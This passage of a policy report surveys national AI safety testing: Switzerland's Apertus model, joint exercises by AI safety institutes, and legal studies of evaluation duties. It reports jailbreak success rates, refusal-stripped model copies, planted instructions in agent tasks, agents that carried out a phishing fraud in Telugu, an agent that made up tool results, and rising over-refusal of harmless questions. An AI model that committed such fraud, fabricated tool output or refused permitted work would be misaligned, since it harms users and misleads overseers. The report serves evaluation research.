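Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, launched the Swiss AI Initiative in 2023, according to About Switzerland's *How Switzerland became a global hub for artificial intelligence*. With the national supercomputing centre, they trained Apertus from scratch on 15 trillion tokens and released 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions in September 2025. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the second generation, released in October 2026, which can also process images and sound and has an optional thinking mode.

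The larger model was trained on another 2 trillion tokens in the second round, so its total training took about 6 × 70 billion × 17 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ operations. That is below the EU's threshold for the strictest duties, so the universities tested the model voluntarily.

They also had much less money than Abu Dhabi. The second round was allocated 9 million chip-hours. At the rental price South Korea's ministry assumes for its national teams, that would cost about $60 million, less than 2 percent of the budget for the Abu Dhabi cloud. The two projects have different purposes, so the comparison only gives a sense of scale.

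The Apertus team publishes the training data, the code, copies of the model saved after each stage of training, and a charter of the principles it should follow, as well as the finished model's weights. Researchers can use these to investigate where a behaviour came from. For example, Apertus 1.5 sometimes claims that another company made it, particularly in less common languages. The team checked the data used after pre-training and found nothing that would teach the model another company's identity. They suspect that text written by other AI models passed the trait on without naming any company, but even with all the data they have not confirmed this. AI Singapore can't search Alibaba's data in this way.

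The charter lets outsiders compare a model's behaviour with what its developers intended. The team published the instructions it gave to the AI judge that scored answers against the charter, so a critic can dispute the principles or the scoring. A public body that disagrees with a principle can change it and retrain the model.

The team has also begun to study the model's internal activity. In one project, researchers used a probe, a small program that reads this activity, to detect when a model is making something up. The probe worked on Meta's Llama 3.1 but at first failed on the smaller Apertus model. The numbers inside Apertus grew roughly a hundredfold towards its deeper layers. Once the researchers corrected for this, the probe scored 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The work is closer to alignment research than anything SK Telecom reported about its models, and it prompted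 the Swiss team to revisit part of the training method.

Openness is also meant to spread skills. Swissinfo quotes the view that openness lets thousands of engineers in Switzerland learn to build base models, which few people outside American and Chinese laboratories could do before. The Swiss AI Initiative planned to give researchers 10 to 20 million chip-hours in 2026, according to EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*. That is at least as much as the second round of Apertus received. The initiative's calls for proposals require open results but are not limited to safety.

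### Testing before release

About 16,000 of the 3.7 million text conversations the team used for fine-tuning, or 0.4 percent, were safety examples. That is less than half the share SK Telecom reports for A.X K2. The team relied mainly on later stages for safety, including preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The team then trained the smaller model on the charter in a final stage, which it describes as the most direct source of that model's safe behaviour.

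The team used only three of its safety benchmarks to guide this work and held back the rest, to avoid training the model to pass its own tests. On one of the held-back benchmarks, the smaller model complied with 1.3 percent of plainly harmful requests. K2 Think had scored 0.56 on cases from the same benchmark, which suggests that about 44 of its 100 answers were unsafe. The two teams may have judged answers differently, and the models are a year apart, but the gap is very large.

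Apertus does much worse at resisting harmful requests when they are written to get past its safeguards. Such prompts succeeded 31.5 percent of the time against the smaller Apertus model. Across these and direct requests, the rate was 26.5 percent, compared with 1.6 percent for a similar-sized Qwen model. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they rely mainly on the model's limited ability, rather than its training to refuse, to prevent misuse.

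The team therefore had to test what the model could do without its refusals. It made copies with the refusals removed and tested them on several kinds of malicious use, including weapons, disinformation and child abuse. The tests were in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian, which has many speakers in Switzerland but much less training data. The team concluded that the copies gave no more help with weapons than the web does. The normal model refused less often in Serbian. It also failed to correct harmful health claims in Serbian, though it corrected them consistently in the other four languages.

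Three outside organisations had early access to the models, and a serious enough finding could have stopped the release. Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, a security company, tested the models' usefulness for cyberattacks and found it limited, well below that of other common open-weight models. The other two organisations belong to the federal defence ministry. The Cyber-Defence Campus examined the overall risk, and the Spiez Laboratory had access to test whether the models could help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

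The team has published mostly conclusions from these tests. It keeps its criteria secret because they could help attackers, and offers its full review on request. This secrecy is reasonable for weapons questions, but outsiders can't judge how hard the testers tried. The technical report also leaves out what the Spiez Laboratory found. The British institute published the number of runs and the token budgets for its cyber tests without giving attackers instructions.

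Some findings did change the product. A month before the release, about 50 engineers and experts from 15 organisations tested the models for practical use. One company, OnPrem.ai, found that when the larger model sent a request to an outside tool, it could make up the tool's answer instead of waiting for it. The fault was in a settings file, which the Apertus team corrected before the release.

The two defence bodies' work on Apertus shows that the Swiss state can have its existing specialists test a language model. They could test a foreign open-weight model in the same way. They worked on Apertus at the universities' invitation, and Swiss law does not require anyone to evaluate a general-purpose model that they develop. The government's goals for 2026 included examining whether to expand a federal AI coordination office, with attention to oversight capacity, according to Digital Policy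 Alert's *Federal Council announced 2026 objectives including artificial intelligence authority governance*. An expanded office could decide which models the specialists test next.

### What an outside researcher found in a month

In November 2026, a month after the release, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) of the Idiap Research Institute published *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, an independent test of whether the model would keep personal records confidential. Idiap is also Swiss, but it isn't among the institutions listed on the Apertus report. In each of 90 scenarios, such as a hospital portal or a tax office, the model received invented records of three people and an instruction to give the logged-in user only their own data. The user then tried to get someone else's.

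When the user asked directly, the smaller model disclosed protected data in 26 percent of cases and the larger one in 4 percent. When the user asked indirectly, in ordinary language and with no technical tricks, the rates were 96 and 95 percent. This fault is avoidable, since the same requests worked on Llama 3.3 only 10 percent of the time and never on the larger Gemma 4, though they also mostly worked on Qwen3.

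The saved copies show how the problem developed. The table lists these leaks beside the Apertus team's own figures for how often each copy refused harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. A few of those questions deserve a refusal, so the trend matters more than the exact rate.

| Copy saved after | Smaller model: refusals | Smaller model: indirect leaks | Larger model: refusals | Larger model: indirect leaks |
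|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 3.6% | 71% | 2.9% | 84% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 82% | 24.7% | 96% |
| Preference training | 79.0% | 97% | 67.6% | 95% |
| Charter training | 81.5% | 96% | Not used | Not used |

Apertus became far more cautious but no better at protecting private data. Preference training did cut the larger model's direct leaks from 32 to 4 percent, so the model apparently learned to recognise obvious requests for private data but not subtler ones. A tester with only the final weights would have found the leak but could easily have blamed it all on preference training. The copies from earlier in training show that most of the problem was already there after fine-tuning. They also show that charter training raised the model's charter score but barely affected the leaks, so a good charter score is weak evidence that a model is safe to use in a hospital.

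Thinking made the smaller model worse, as it did with SK Telecom's A.X K2. Across all the privacy requests, the model exposed protected data in 69 percent of replies without thinking and 87 percent with it, including replies where the data appeared only in the written reasoning. Otroshi Shahreza suggests that models may need special training to avoid this, and cites a 2026 paper on the subject. Li and Han, who worked on K2 Think, co-wrote that paper, so researchers in Abu Dhabi may be able to help the Swiss team with part of the problem.

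Another test required local knowledge. Between 1926 and 1973, a Swiss foundation took about 600 children of the Yenish minority from their families, under a programme whose official name presents it as relief work. The smaller Apertus model gave inadequate answers to 75 percent of questions about this history, and the larger one to 22 percent. The smaller model tended to describe a children's charity when asked about the programme by name, but mostly described the removals when asked what happened to Yenish children. It had learned the facts but did not connect them with the name. Google's larger Gemma 4 model gave inadequate answers to only 7 percent of the questions, so a national model isn't necessarily the most accurate on its own country's history.

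There are two reasons for caution about the results. First, an AI model wrote the questions and another checked the translations, with no review by native speakers, and the Romansh and Swiss German versions were the least natural. Second, the written instruction was the only protection, whereas a well-designed hospital system would never show the model another patient's record. But public bodies are already adopting Apertus for sensitive work. The canton of Ticino has fine-tuned it to translate confidential documents, and it beats one of Meta's Llama models at this task, according to CNAS. Translation doesn't require the model to hide one person's data from another, but a canton that built a chatbot for residents would need to know about the leak.

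### Money, training and openness

The UAE has invested far more in AI than Switzerland, yet the Swiss published more demanding tests and had outside specialists check their model. Money is therefore a poor explanation for the difference, and a large AI budget need not produce much published safety work. The comparison doesn't show that money is useless, however, because most of the disclosed Emirati investment may have nothing to do with language models.

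Training from scratch doesn't explain the difference either. Falcon 180B, which the Emirati institute trained itself, came with a warning to users, while the first K2 Think, adapted from a Chinese model, came with 23 safety scores. But K2 Think was released two years later, and developers generally published more about safety by then. SK Telecom also trained its first national model from scratch and released it without safety results.

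Openness fits the evidence better, at least as an aid to finding faults, but it doesn't make a model safe. Olmo 3, an American family that is also fully open, includes a small model that disclosed private data in response to 60 percent of direct requests, more than twice the rate of the smaller Apertus model. K2 Think was also fairly open. Its developers released the weights and code and trained it on public datasets, but they couldn't release the history of Qwen, its base model.

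Two countries are too few to separate openness from its likely causes. The Swiss universities wanted a model that public administrations could trust, and that aim could have led them to publish their data and also to test more carefully. The K2 Think team was mainly trying out methods for mathematical reasoning. Emirati institutes may also have run tests they didn't publish. A fairer comparison would run the same tests on both countries' current models. The first K2 Think's weights are public, so anyone could already run the Idiap questions on it.

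## Joint testing by national safety institutes

Two laboratories can run the same test on the same model and get different scores, so testers need to agree on their methods before they can compare models across countries. Nine countries and the European Union have been working on this since 2024 through a network of safety institutes. They have learned a lot about testing from three joint exercises, but the exercises gave them no power over any developer.

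### What the network can require

Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Its experts first met in San Francisco that November. The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy signed the founding statement but were not among the first members, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). India, the UAE and Switzerland are also not members.

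The founding statement lists what members "may" do together, such as coordinating research and developing tests, but sets no specific goals. A body founded on those terms can't require members to test models, developers to supply them, or anyone to fix problems found in testing.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator (MLex, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*, 2025). The UK described the change as a new focus on long-term priorities, but the joint exercises had been about measurement from the start, so the work changed less than the new name suggests.

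### One model, three scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot on Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta. They used three public benchmarks: school mathematics, reading comprehension with some unanswerable questions, and a test in 14 languages. The first two were probably too easy to tell good models apart, but the institutes mainly wanted to find out whether they could get the same results as each other.

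*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that the US, British and Singaporean institutes at first got different scores for the same model on a mathematics test. All three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The US institute scored it at 96.4 percent, the British at 94.8 and Singapore's at 89.9. The teams shared their code and logs and traced the differences to two settings: how long the model's answer could be, and how the software picked the final answer out of the text. Once they aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 percent. The model's apparent error rate there fell from 10.1 to 3.8 percent, so about three fifths of the mistakes Singapore first recorded came from its test settings.

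On the reading test, the teams deliberately gave the model different instructions. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving the prompt, and the model scored 82.7. The Singaporean team used basic instructions with four examples, and the model scored 77.5. The British team used basic instructions with no examples, and it scored 73.3. None of these scores is wrong, but a tester looking for dangerous abilities should want the highest, because an attacker will also work on the prompt.

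### Ten languages and their graders

For the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Singapore and Japan led a test of whether the safeguards of two models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, hold outside English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The 699 English prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get past a model's safeguards. Most came from existing American test sets, and 48 came from a dataset made at Japan's National Institute of Informatics.

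Members produced more than 6,000 translated prompts in Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Singapore ran the tests in every language with Moonshot, its open-source testing software, and each institute then graded the answers in the languages its staff knew. Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests on their own systems.

The graders found 85.1 percent of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7 percent of the other's. The published results don't show which model got which score. Scores in most languages were a little lower than in English, and jailbreaks were the weakest area. South Korea's reviewers examined 127 jailbreak prompts that had produced different answers in Korean and English. The attack worked only in Korean for 98 of them and only in English for the other 29. On privacy, however, both models did worse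 in English than in their best other language.

A separate AI model graded the same answers. It disagreed with the human graders most often in Japanese, at 18.9 percent, followed by Telugu at 15.0, Mandarin at 10.6, Farsi at 8.9, French at 8.3 and Korean at 6.7. In most of these disagreements, the model being tested had given a warning followed by harmful details, and the automated grader accepted the answer because of the warning. In one case, the automated grader passed an answer that the human grader did not. The user wanted to run a DNA test on a named man's lock of hair, and the model mentioned legal considerations but also explained what the test would require.

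The network's first summary, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025), linked such discrepancies especially to languages with less training text, such as Telugu and Farsi. Scarce training text can't be the whole explanation, because Japanese had the most discrepancies and Kiswahili wasn't among the worst six languages. Some of the disagreement probably came from the human reviewers. South Korea's four reviewers often differed and sometimes changed their minds on a second reading, and most languages had few reviewers. The automated grader would also look worse when compared with a strict national team than with a lenient one.

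Law varies between countries too. Canada's reviewers judged the Cantonese answers by the circumstances of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to get the model to infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016.

Britain led a separate cyber strand, which tested Mistral Large on an internal French benchmark of 13,000 prompts and on Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks. Japan and South Korea translated material to see whether language affected the model's skill. The members agreed on their settings beforehand and all used Inspect, the British testing software, so they had much less reconciling to do than after the pilot. The summary gives no success rates, so outsiders can't tell whether language made a difference.

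### Agents asked to commit fraud

The members published their next exercise in July 2025, when they met in Vancouver. It tested AI agents that could use tools such as email or a banking service. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that this strand used 156 tasks in English and eight other languages: Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. The two agents, which the report doesn't name, were a larger closed-weight model and a smaller open-weight one. All the tools were simulated.

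In some tasks, the user asked outright for something harmful. In others, the user's request was innocent, but a file or web page contained a planted instruction to steal data or money. The rest involved harmless but vague or careless requests, such as posting a batch of tweets, one of which contained a password.

The larger agent passed 46 percent of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23 percent, far below the rates in February's conversation tests. But these rates reflect skill as well as safety, because an agent that couldn't work a tool could fail a harmless task. Lack of skill can also make an agent look safer than it is. In Farsi, the agents often started harmful tasks but completed only part of them. Canada's reviewers concluded that the agents were less capable in Farsi, not more careful, and expected them to become less safe there as they improved. A government that tests a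 model in its own language and finds little harm should therefore check whether the model was capable of doing the harm.

Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks. One told the agent to pose as customer service for Safaricom, a Kenyan phone company, and send a customer a fake link for changing the PIN of an M-Pesa mobile money account. Both agents refused the task in English but carried it out in Telugu. Finding this required Kenyan knowledge of the fraud and Canadian reviewers who could read Telugu, so it is probably the best argument in either report for joint testing.

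Two AI judges also graded the agents. One disagreed with the human graders on 15 to 36 percent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 percent, depending on the language. When they disagreed, the AI judges were usually too lenient. In one case they treated an instruction to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

The human grades also have problems. Thirteen of the fraud tasks contained planted instructions. The larger agent passed 31 percent of these tasks in English, 8 percent in Mandarin and 100 percent in Kiswahili. Differences this large are more likely to come from national teams applying the rules differently, or from planted instructions that didn't work as intended after translation, than from the model's behaviour. Each result came from a single run, which makes the cause harder to identify.

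### Cyber tests and broken tasks

In the cyber strand, the British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two openly released models on Cybench and on 79 easier tasks from another benchmark, InterCode. The models had ten attempts at each task. The testers then changed one setting at a time to see which settings affected the results. The better model solved about two thirds of the InterCode tasks but about a tenth of the Cybench tasks.

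Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens per attempt produced almost no extra successes. One model tended to give up early, and the other repeated plans that had already failed. Seah and colleagues warn that stronger models may behave differently, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. An institute that had set its limit from the 2025 results would have badly underestimated that model.

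Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, worsened one model's results and made little difference to the other's. The report's list of key findings swaps the two models, which are easy to confuse because they are called only E and F.

Some of the tasks were faulty. One told the agent to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", and four of the ten attempts failed because of this error. A keyword search found signs of problems in the test environment, such as missing files or failed downloads, in 13 percent of one model's failures and 40 percent of the other's. The report therefore recommends checking that agents can complete every task.

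The British institute had led this work, but a mistake in its instructions misled some of the agents in the July 2026 incident. It then announced systematic checks that each task is solvable, but only after the incident. Agreeing on a good practice evidently doesn't ensure that even the member who proposed it will follow it.

### The 2026 consensus

In February 2026 the network published a list of practices for automated evaluations that its members agree on, based partly on the talks in San Diego. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the British institute, UK AISI, sets them out. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they build it, and report their methods so that others can repeat it. They should state how uncertain the result is and look for faults, for instance by reading transcripts. They should also choose between measuring a model's best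 performance and its performance in ordinary use. The American and British reading scores in the pilot had differed because of this choice.

The members did not settle whether every evaluation needs a risk model, an account of how the ability being measured could lead to harm. Some evaluators use one, but many public benchmarks measure general ability and aren't tied to a particular harm. The case for a risk model seems strong for a safety institute, since a minister can't do much with a score that hasn't been linked to a danger. The members also left open how much to publish about dangerous tests and how to evaluate a whole product rather than the model inside it.

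They met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance document, written for independent evaluators. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also lists papers by three members on the open questions. In its paper, France advises evaluators with few resources to ask first what decision a test could change, then run a quick version of the test and go deeper only if it finds something. The next guidance will focus on agents. Neither of these 2026 announcements mentions a fourth joint exercise.

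### Who led and who learned

| Exercise | Models | Led by | Tests run by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | US, UK, Singapore | The same three |
| Languages, February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Singapore, Japan | Singapore, with repeats by Japan and Australia |
| Cyber, February 2025 | Mistral Large | UK | UK |
| Fraud and leaks, July 2025 | One closed, one open, unnamed | Singapore | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea |
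| Cyber, July 2025 | Two open, unnamed | UK | UK, EU AI Office, Australia |

Middle powers have supplied most of the leadership and software. The United States helped lead the pilot but isn't listed as a participant in the July 2025 exercise. The cyber testers did use an American version of Cybench. Singapore and Britain could evidently organise a large test without American leadership, but they still relied on companies for the models, and Mistral is the only named developer based in a middle power.

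The members that ran tests probably learned the most. The EU's AI Office, for example, was running cyber evaluations of agents a year before it gained the power to demand access to a model. That experience is useful if the staff who gained it stay.

Kenya's part was smaller but went beyond translation. Its team wrote the ten fraud tasks and the mock tools for them, graded the Kiswahili answers and helped analyse the cyber results. Other members translated the Kenyan tasks into their own languages, and Singapore replaced M-Pesa with an Indian service in the Hindi version. Both full reports appear to group contributors by country, and what seems to be Kenya's group has the same four people in each, so some of the experience carried over. But neither report describes Kenya running a model itself, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources doesn't list Kenya among the attendees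 of the Vancouver meeting. Inspect and Moonshot are free, so software wouldn't stop Kenya from running its own tests, but it would still need computing power and permanent staff, which the exercises didn't provide.

### Testing after release

Except for two closed models in the fraud strand, every model that the network has named was open-weight and already public. The two models in the 2025 cyber strand were also openly released. Of the closed models, one was tested as an agent and the other was used as a judge, and nothing in the report suggests that the testers had either before the public did.

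Open models were a sensible choice for practice because several institutes can run the same file and compare complete logs without asking a developer's permission. But a serious finding about a model already in circulation could only improve the next version or warn current users. The network also told readers not to treat its February 2025 results as evidence of whether any system was fit for release.

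To catch a failure before release, at least one member needs early access and a quick way to warn the others. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, reviewed the preparations of 24 countries and found that one of the clearest gaps was in sharing information about risks across borders and holding exercises for it. The network hasn't practised this in its exercises either. A useful drill would have one institute find a dangerous ability in an unreleased model and warn the other nine members within a day. The developer would have to agree first, because an institute that receives a model in confidence may not be free to share what it finds.

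## What the national programs have in common and where they differ

National institutes can now run the same test and agree on the score, but their positions within their own countries differ widely. The table shows the answers to the five questions for each program as of early December 2026. "No public evidence" means the people responsible for a program have described it publicly without mentioning something they would normally report.

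| Program | Own staff and money | Own tests | Access to the models that matter | Own alignment research | A way to make findings count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Over 100 technical staff, about £60 million a year | Cyber ranges, run in its own Inspect software | Early access by agreement, which Washington interrupted in September | In-house research and £27 million in grants | Developers' goodwill |
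| EU, with France and Germany | Over 40 people in the AI Office's safety unit; French testers on loan; German institute still being designed | Mostly bought from contractors | Legal right to test models sold in the EU, not yet used | Outside advice on loss of control; German money for LawZero | Orders, fines and removal from the market |
| South Korea | A state institute and SK Telecom's own team | SK Telecom's 224 attacks in Korean | Full, for national models | Safety training; no public evidence that SK Telecom studies concealed aims | The ministry can drop a team but has announced no safety score |
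| Canada | About C$10 million a year, due to grow | Grades joint tests; has advertised for frontier testers | Relies largely on British information | Academic grants and up to C$150 million for LawZero | No legal power |
| Japan | 31 staff in April, 60 planned; ¥8.8 billion in temporary money | Guides, plus data and tools that others made | Agreement with Anthropic that does not promise unreleased models | Safety data from the National Institute of Informatics | Conditions in government purchasing |
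| Singapore | University-based institute and AI Singapore's researchers | SEA-SafeguardBench, AI Verify and Moonshot | Open-weight models | University research on safer model design | Voluntary use by companies |
| India | About $2.5 million over five years; no public evidence of a director or staff | Anvil, a red-teaming tool in development | No right of access | A university project on unlearning | Guidelines without penalties; a list of approved suppliers is planned |
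| United Arab Emirates | University researchers; no public testing body | 23 public benchmarks, one co-written by K2 Think's developers | Full, for national models | University work on private data in models' reasoning | A federal authority with enforcement powers, but no duty to test |
| Switzerland | University team and two defence bodies | Tests of dangerous abilities with refusals removed | Full for Apertus, including its training data | Charter training and studies of internal activity | A serious finding could have stopped Apertus's release |

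No program does well on all five. Britain has the people and the tests, and the European Commission has the power. Canada has put most of its new safety money into alignment research. South Korea, the UAE and Switzerland have full access only to models far from the frontier, so they would still have to ask for early access to the next Claude or GPT.

### Builders and testers

In South Korea and the UAE, the published safety tests of the best-known national models come from their developers, and in Singapore they come largely from AI Singapore and its partners. This helps because a team that finds a weakness can retrain the model itself, but the same team also decides what the public learns. SK Telecom released A.X K1 without a failure rate, and AI Singapore released SEA-LION v4.5 without adversarial testing. Apparently, no one else was responsible for objecting in either case.

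The Swiss universities also did most of their own testing, but they gave three outside organisations early access. In Britain, Brussels and Ottawa, the testers and the model builders have different employers. Japan is in between, because its institute depends on model builders for some of its safety data.

Building AI models is neither necessary nor sufficient for becoming skilled at testing them. The British institute became the strongest public tester among these countries without training a model. The UAE built Falcon 180B but left its guardrails to users, and the Indian government's accounts of its national models contain no safety results.

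Building a model seems to help people test it in their own language, as with SK Telecom's Korean-language attacks and the Apertus team's tests in Serbian. But only the Apertus team, among the builders of national models described here, is known to have tested how much damage a model could do once someone removes its refusals. Elsewhere, this kind of testing comes mainly from the British institute, with the EU's AI Office and Australia joining in on cyber tests.

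Most builders have had little reason to try such tests, so we can't conclude that they are unable to do them. A British cyber range, for example, can't usefully measure a model that fails at the first step. South Korea's planned frontier program will better show whether builders develop this skill when their own models require it.

### What governments have written down

Governments also mostly leave testing to the organisation that makes or uses the AI. The best evidence is the August 2026 study by Schwab and colleagues of laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills in twenty middle-power jurisdictions. They searched official sources between 8 June and 30 July and kept 101 documents that deal with general-purpose AI. For each provision in these documents, they recorded who had to do what, at which stage, and with what legal force.

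They recorded 382 provisions and 205 confirmed absences, where a complete search had found nothing. An AI model, Claude Opus, suggested the codes for about four fifths of these records, and a researcher checked each one against the original text. Outside experts then reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

Sixteen of the jurisdictions have a total of 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI. Only six of these, about 4 percent, are in binding law, compared with 22 percent of all the provisions in the study, so governments have been especially reluctant to make testing compulsory. Ninety provisions allow self-assessment, and thirty allow or require an independent tester. Some allow either and are counted in both groups.

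Only two of the six binding provisions apply to the company that built the model: Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act. Two others only set up institutions. Another has the AI Office check certain systems built on general-purpose models before they go on sale, and a Brazilian one requires audits of the impact assessments that courts make of their own AI.

The study's abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but its detailed count includes the Korean article. If the article belongs in the count, the EU is not the only jurisdiction with such a duty. South Korea's strictest class of model is very narrow in any case. A model must pass the computing threshold, be state of the art, and meet a test of severity, whereas the EU presumes systemic risk from computing alone and lets the developer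 argue otherwise.

The provisions are also vague about what to test. Safety testing appears in 21 of them, usually without a benchmark or a passing score, so a developer could comply by choosing an easy test. Human uplift testing appears only twice, in the EU's Code of Practice and in the British institute's 2024 account of its methods. Four provisions cover whether people can stop or override a system. Three of these come from the Australian state of New South Wales, whose rules for its own agencies also cover deception and self-preservation.

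### Eleven testing bodies, one with power

Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a body with a mandate to evaluate AI: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Only the EU's body can act on its findings. The other ten can publish results or advise a minister, but they can't order a developer to change a model.

Even eleven is a generous count of working evaluation bodies, because Germany's institute was still a plan in September 2026 and India had not formally constituted its own by October. Schwab and colleagues list Switzerland among the countries with an evaluation body but found no Swiss provisions on evaluating general-purpose AI.

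The UAE has the opposite arrangement to Britain's, with specialised AI authorities that can enforce rules but no public institute to tell them what a model can do. Schwab and colleagues identified 144 public bodies with a role in governing AI. Of the 31 created for that purpose, only four have enforcement powers: two Emirati bodies, the EU's AI Office, and a Kenyan office that exists only in a bill.

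Power to act on a finding also depends on hearing about failures, and ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no rule of their own requiring serious AI incidents to be reported. France and Germany are among the ten, though EU law requires reporting there. Only three provisions in the study set both a deadline for reporting and a penalty for missing it. Two come from EU law, and the third applies to Brazilian courts.

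### Four ways to get a model tested

Schwab and colleagues group the jurisdictions' approaches to evaluation into four types, by who must do the testing and why anyone would comply.

- Binding duties on developers: the EU requires companies to test their most capable models and can penalise those that don't.
- The state as tester: Britain, Japan and Canada build public capacity, and developers take part by agreement.
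- Published methods: Singapore and India explain how to test but leave companies to decide whether to do so. Singapore has also promised, in its 2023 national strategy, that the government will test frontier models itself.
- Borrowed authority: Australia and the UAE rely on bodies that already had power over someone, such as a government buyer or a bank supervisor. The UAE's central bank, for instance, expects banks to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year.

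Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have bills that would move them into the EU's family, but none had passed by the end of July. Two Chilean experts told the researchers they expected their country's bill to go no further in its present form. South Korea doesn't appear in any of the four families, which is surprising because it has one of the two binding duties on developers.

The families are useful for predicting who can refuse a test, but much less useful for judging skill. Britain and Japan are in the same family, yet Japan's institute has lacked the resources to run evaluations itself. Switzerland fits no family because it has no provisions to classify, but the Apertus team had outside specialists examine its model for weapons and cyberattack risks before release. A ranking of Japan and Switzerland based on their documents would probably put them in the wrong order.

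This follows from the method, because Schwab and colleagues coded legal texts and institutions' formal powers but did not measure staff, budgets or technical ability. They also excluded defence and national security, so they would miss much of the work of the two Swiss defence bodies and of any classified testing in Britain. Their categories come partly from the EU's AI Act, which makes it easier for the EU to look complete. They used AI-assisted translation with further checks for Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean documents.

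Companies can also face more pressure than the law formally imposes. Japan's 2026 guideline on buying generative AI requires suppliers to complete check sheets and calls for verification before a system goes into use and again after a major update to the model. The guideline is not legally enforceable, but an expert on Japan told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". The expert gave the example of telecommunications, where officials used guidance to exclude a supplier without ever naming it.

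That one anonymous interview can't show how reliably Japanese companies comply with guidance on AI. The UAE offers some support for the idea that guidance can put real pressure on companies, because a bank there that ignores its supervisor's guidance may lose its licence. If guidance often has this effect, the count of six binding provisions out of 136 understates what companies have to do. But the pressure applies mainly to suppliers and banks.

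### A wider comparison of 24 countries

Qiao and colleagues came closer to measuring practice in the World Internet Conference's November 2026 assessment of how prepared 24 countries are for frontier AI risks. Two of the project's three leaders work at Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and the third, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, works at the University of Cambridge. The writing group came from Chinese research institutions and the conference organisation. Contributors included people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and European safety groups.

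The sample extends beyond middle powers to include the United States and China, along with countries such as Ethiopia and Viet Nam, but it omits Switzerland. The researchers graded each country on 22 indicators using public documents available by 31 August, and treated the top two of five grades as "relatively stable arrangements".

Of the 24 countries, nearly half (at most eleven) reached that level for safety research, and fewer than 40 percent (at most nine) did so for red-teaming and related testing. If the United States and China both reached it for red-teaming, which seems likely, at most seven of the other 22 countries did.

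The criteria are fairly easy to meet. For safety research, a country needs a national research body or program, an official safety report since 2024, and either dedicated funding or an official method of assessing risk. For red-teaming, its domestic institutions need only have published attack results for a specific model and test results for a complete system or agent, however poor those results are. Companies count as domestic institutions, so one developer's report can help its country qualify even if no public body could repeat the test.

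Only about one fifth of the countries had stable arrangements for limiting risky deployments. To count, a country also needed evidence that an authority had suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024. This finding agrees with the legal study, though the two samples overlap and both studies rely on published documents. Qiao and colleagues warn that they may have missed some countries' arrangements, which could matter most for governments that publish little.

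### Counting safety research

Paper counts give a rough idea of how many people in a country could do this work. The fullest breakdown by country is ETO's *AI safety*, a set of statistics for 2019 to 2024 from a research centre at Georgetown University. For 2025, the nearest equivalent is in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which counts papers on responsible AI at six leading conferences.

| Country | Safety papers, 2019–2024 (ETO) | Most-cited safety papers, 2019–2024 (ETO) | Responsible AI papers, 2025 (Stanford HAI) |
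|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 1,643 | 394 |
| China | 6,772 | 916 | 812 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 264 | 68 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 313 | 103 |
| India | 2,327 | 100 | Outside the top ten |
| Canada | 1,486 | 209 | 54 |
| France | 1,159 | Outside the top ten | Outside the top ten |
| Japan | 931 | Outside the top ten | Outside the top ten |
| Singapore | Outside the top ten | 165 | 112 |
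| South Korea | Outside the top ten | 99 | 57 |

ETO counts English-language papers with at least one author at an organisation in the country. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* explains that its definition of safety is very broad. A machine-learning model selects the papers, with some false positives. The second column appears to count the highly cited papers in the same collection. Stanford HAI searches for keywords and includes papers on fairness, privacy and transparency. Of the 1,521 papers it found for 2025, 641 concerned security and safety, but it doesn't break down the 641 by country.

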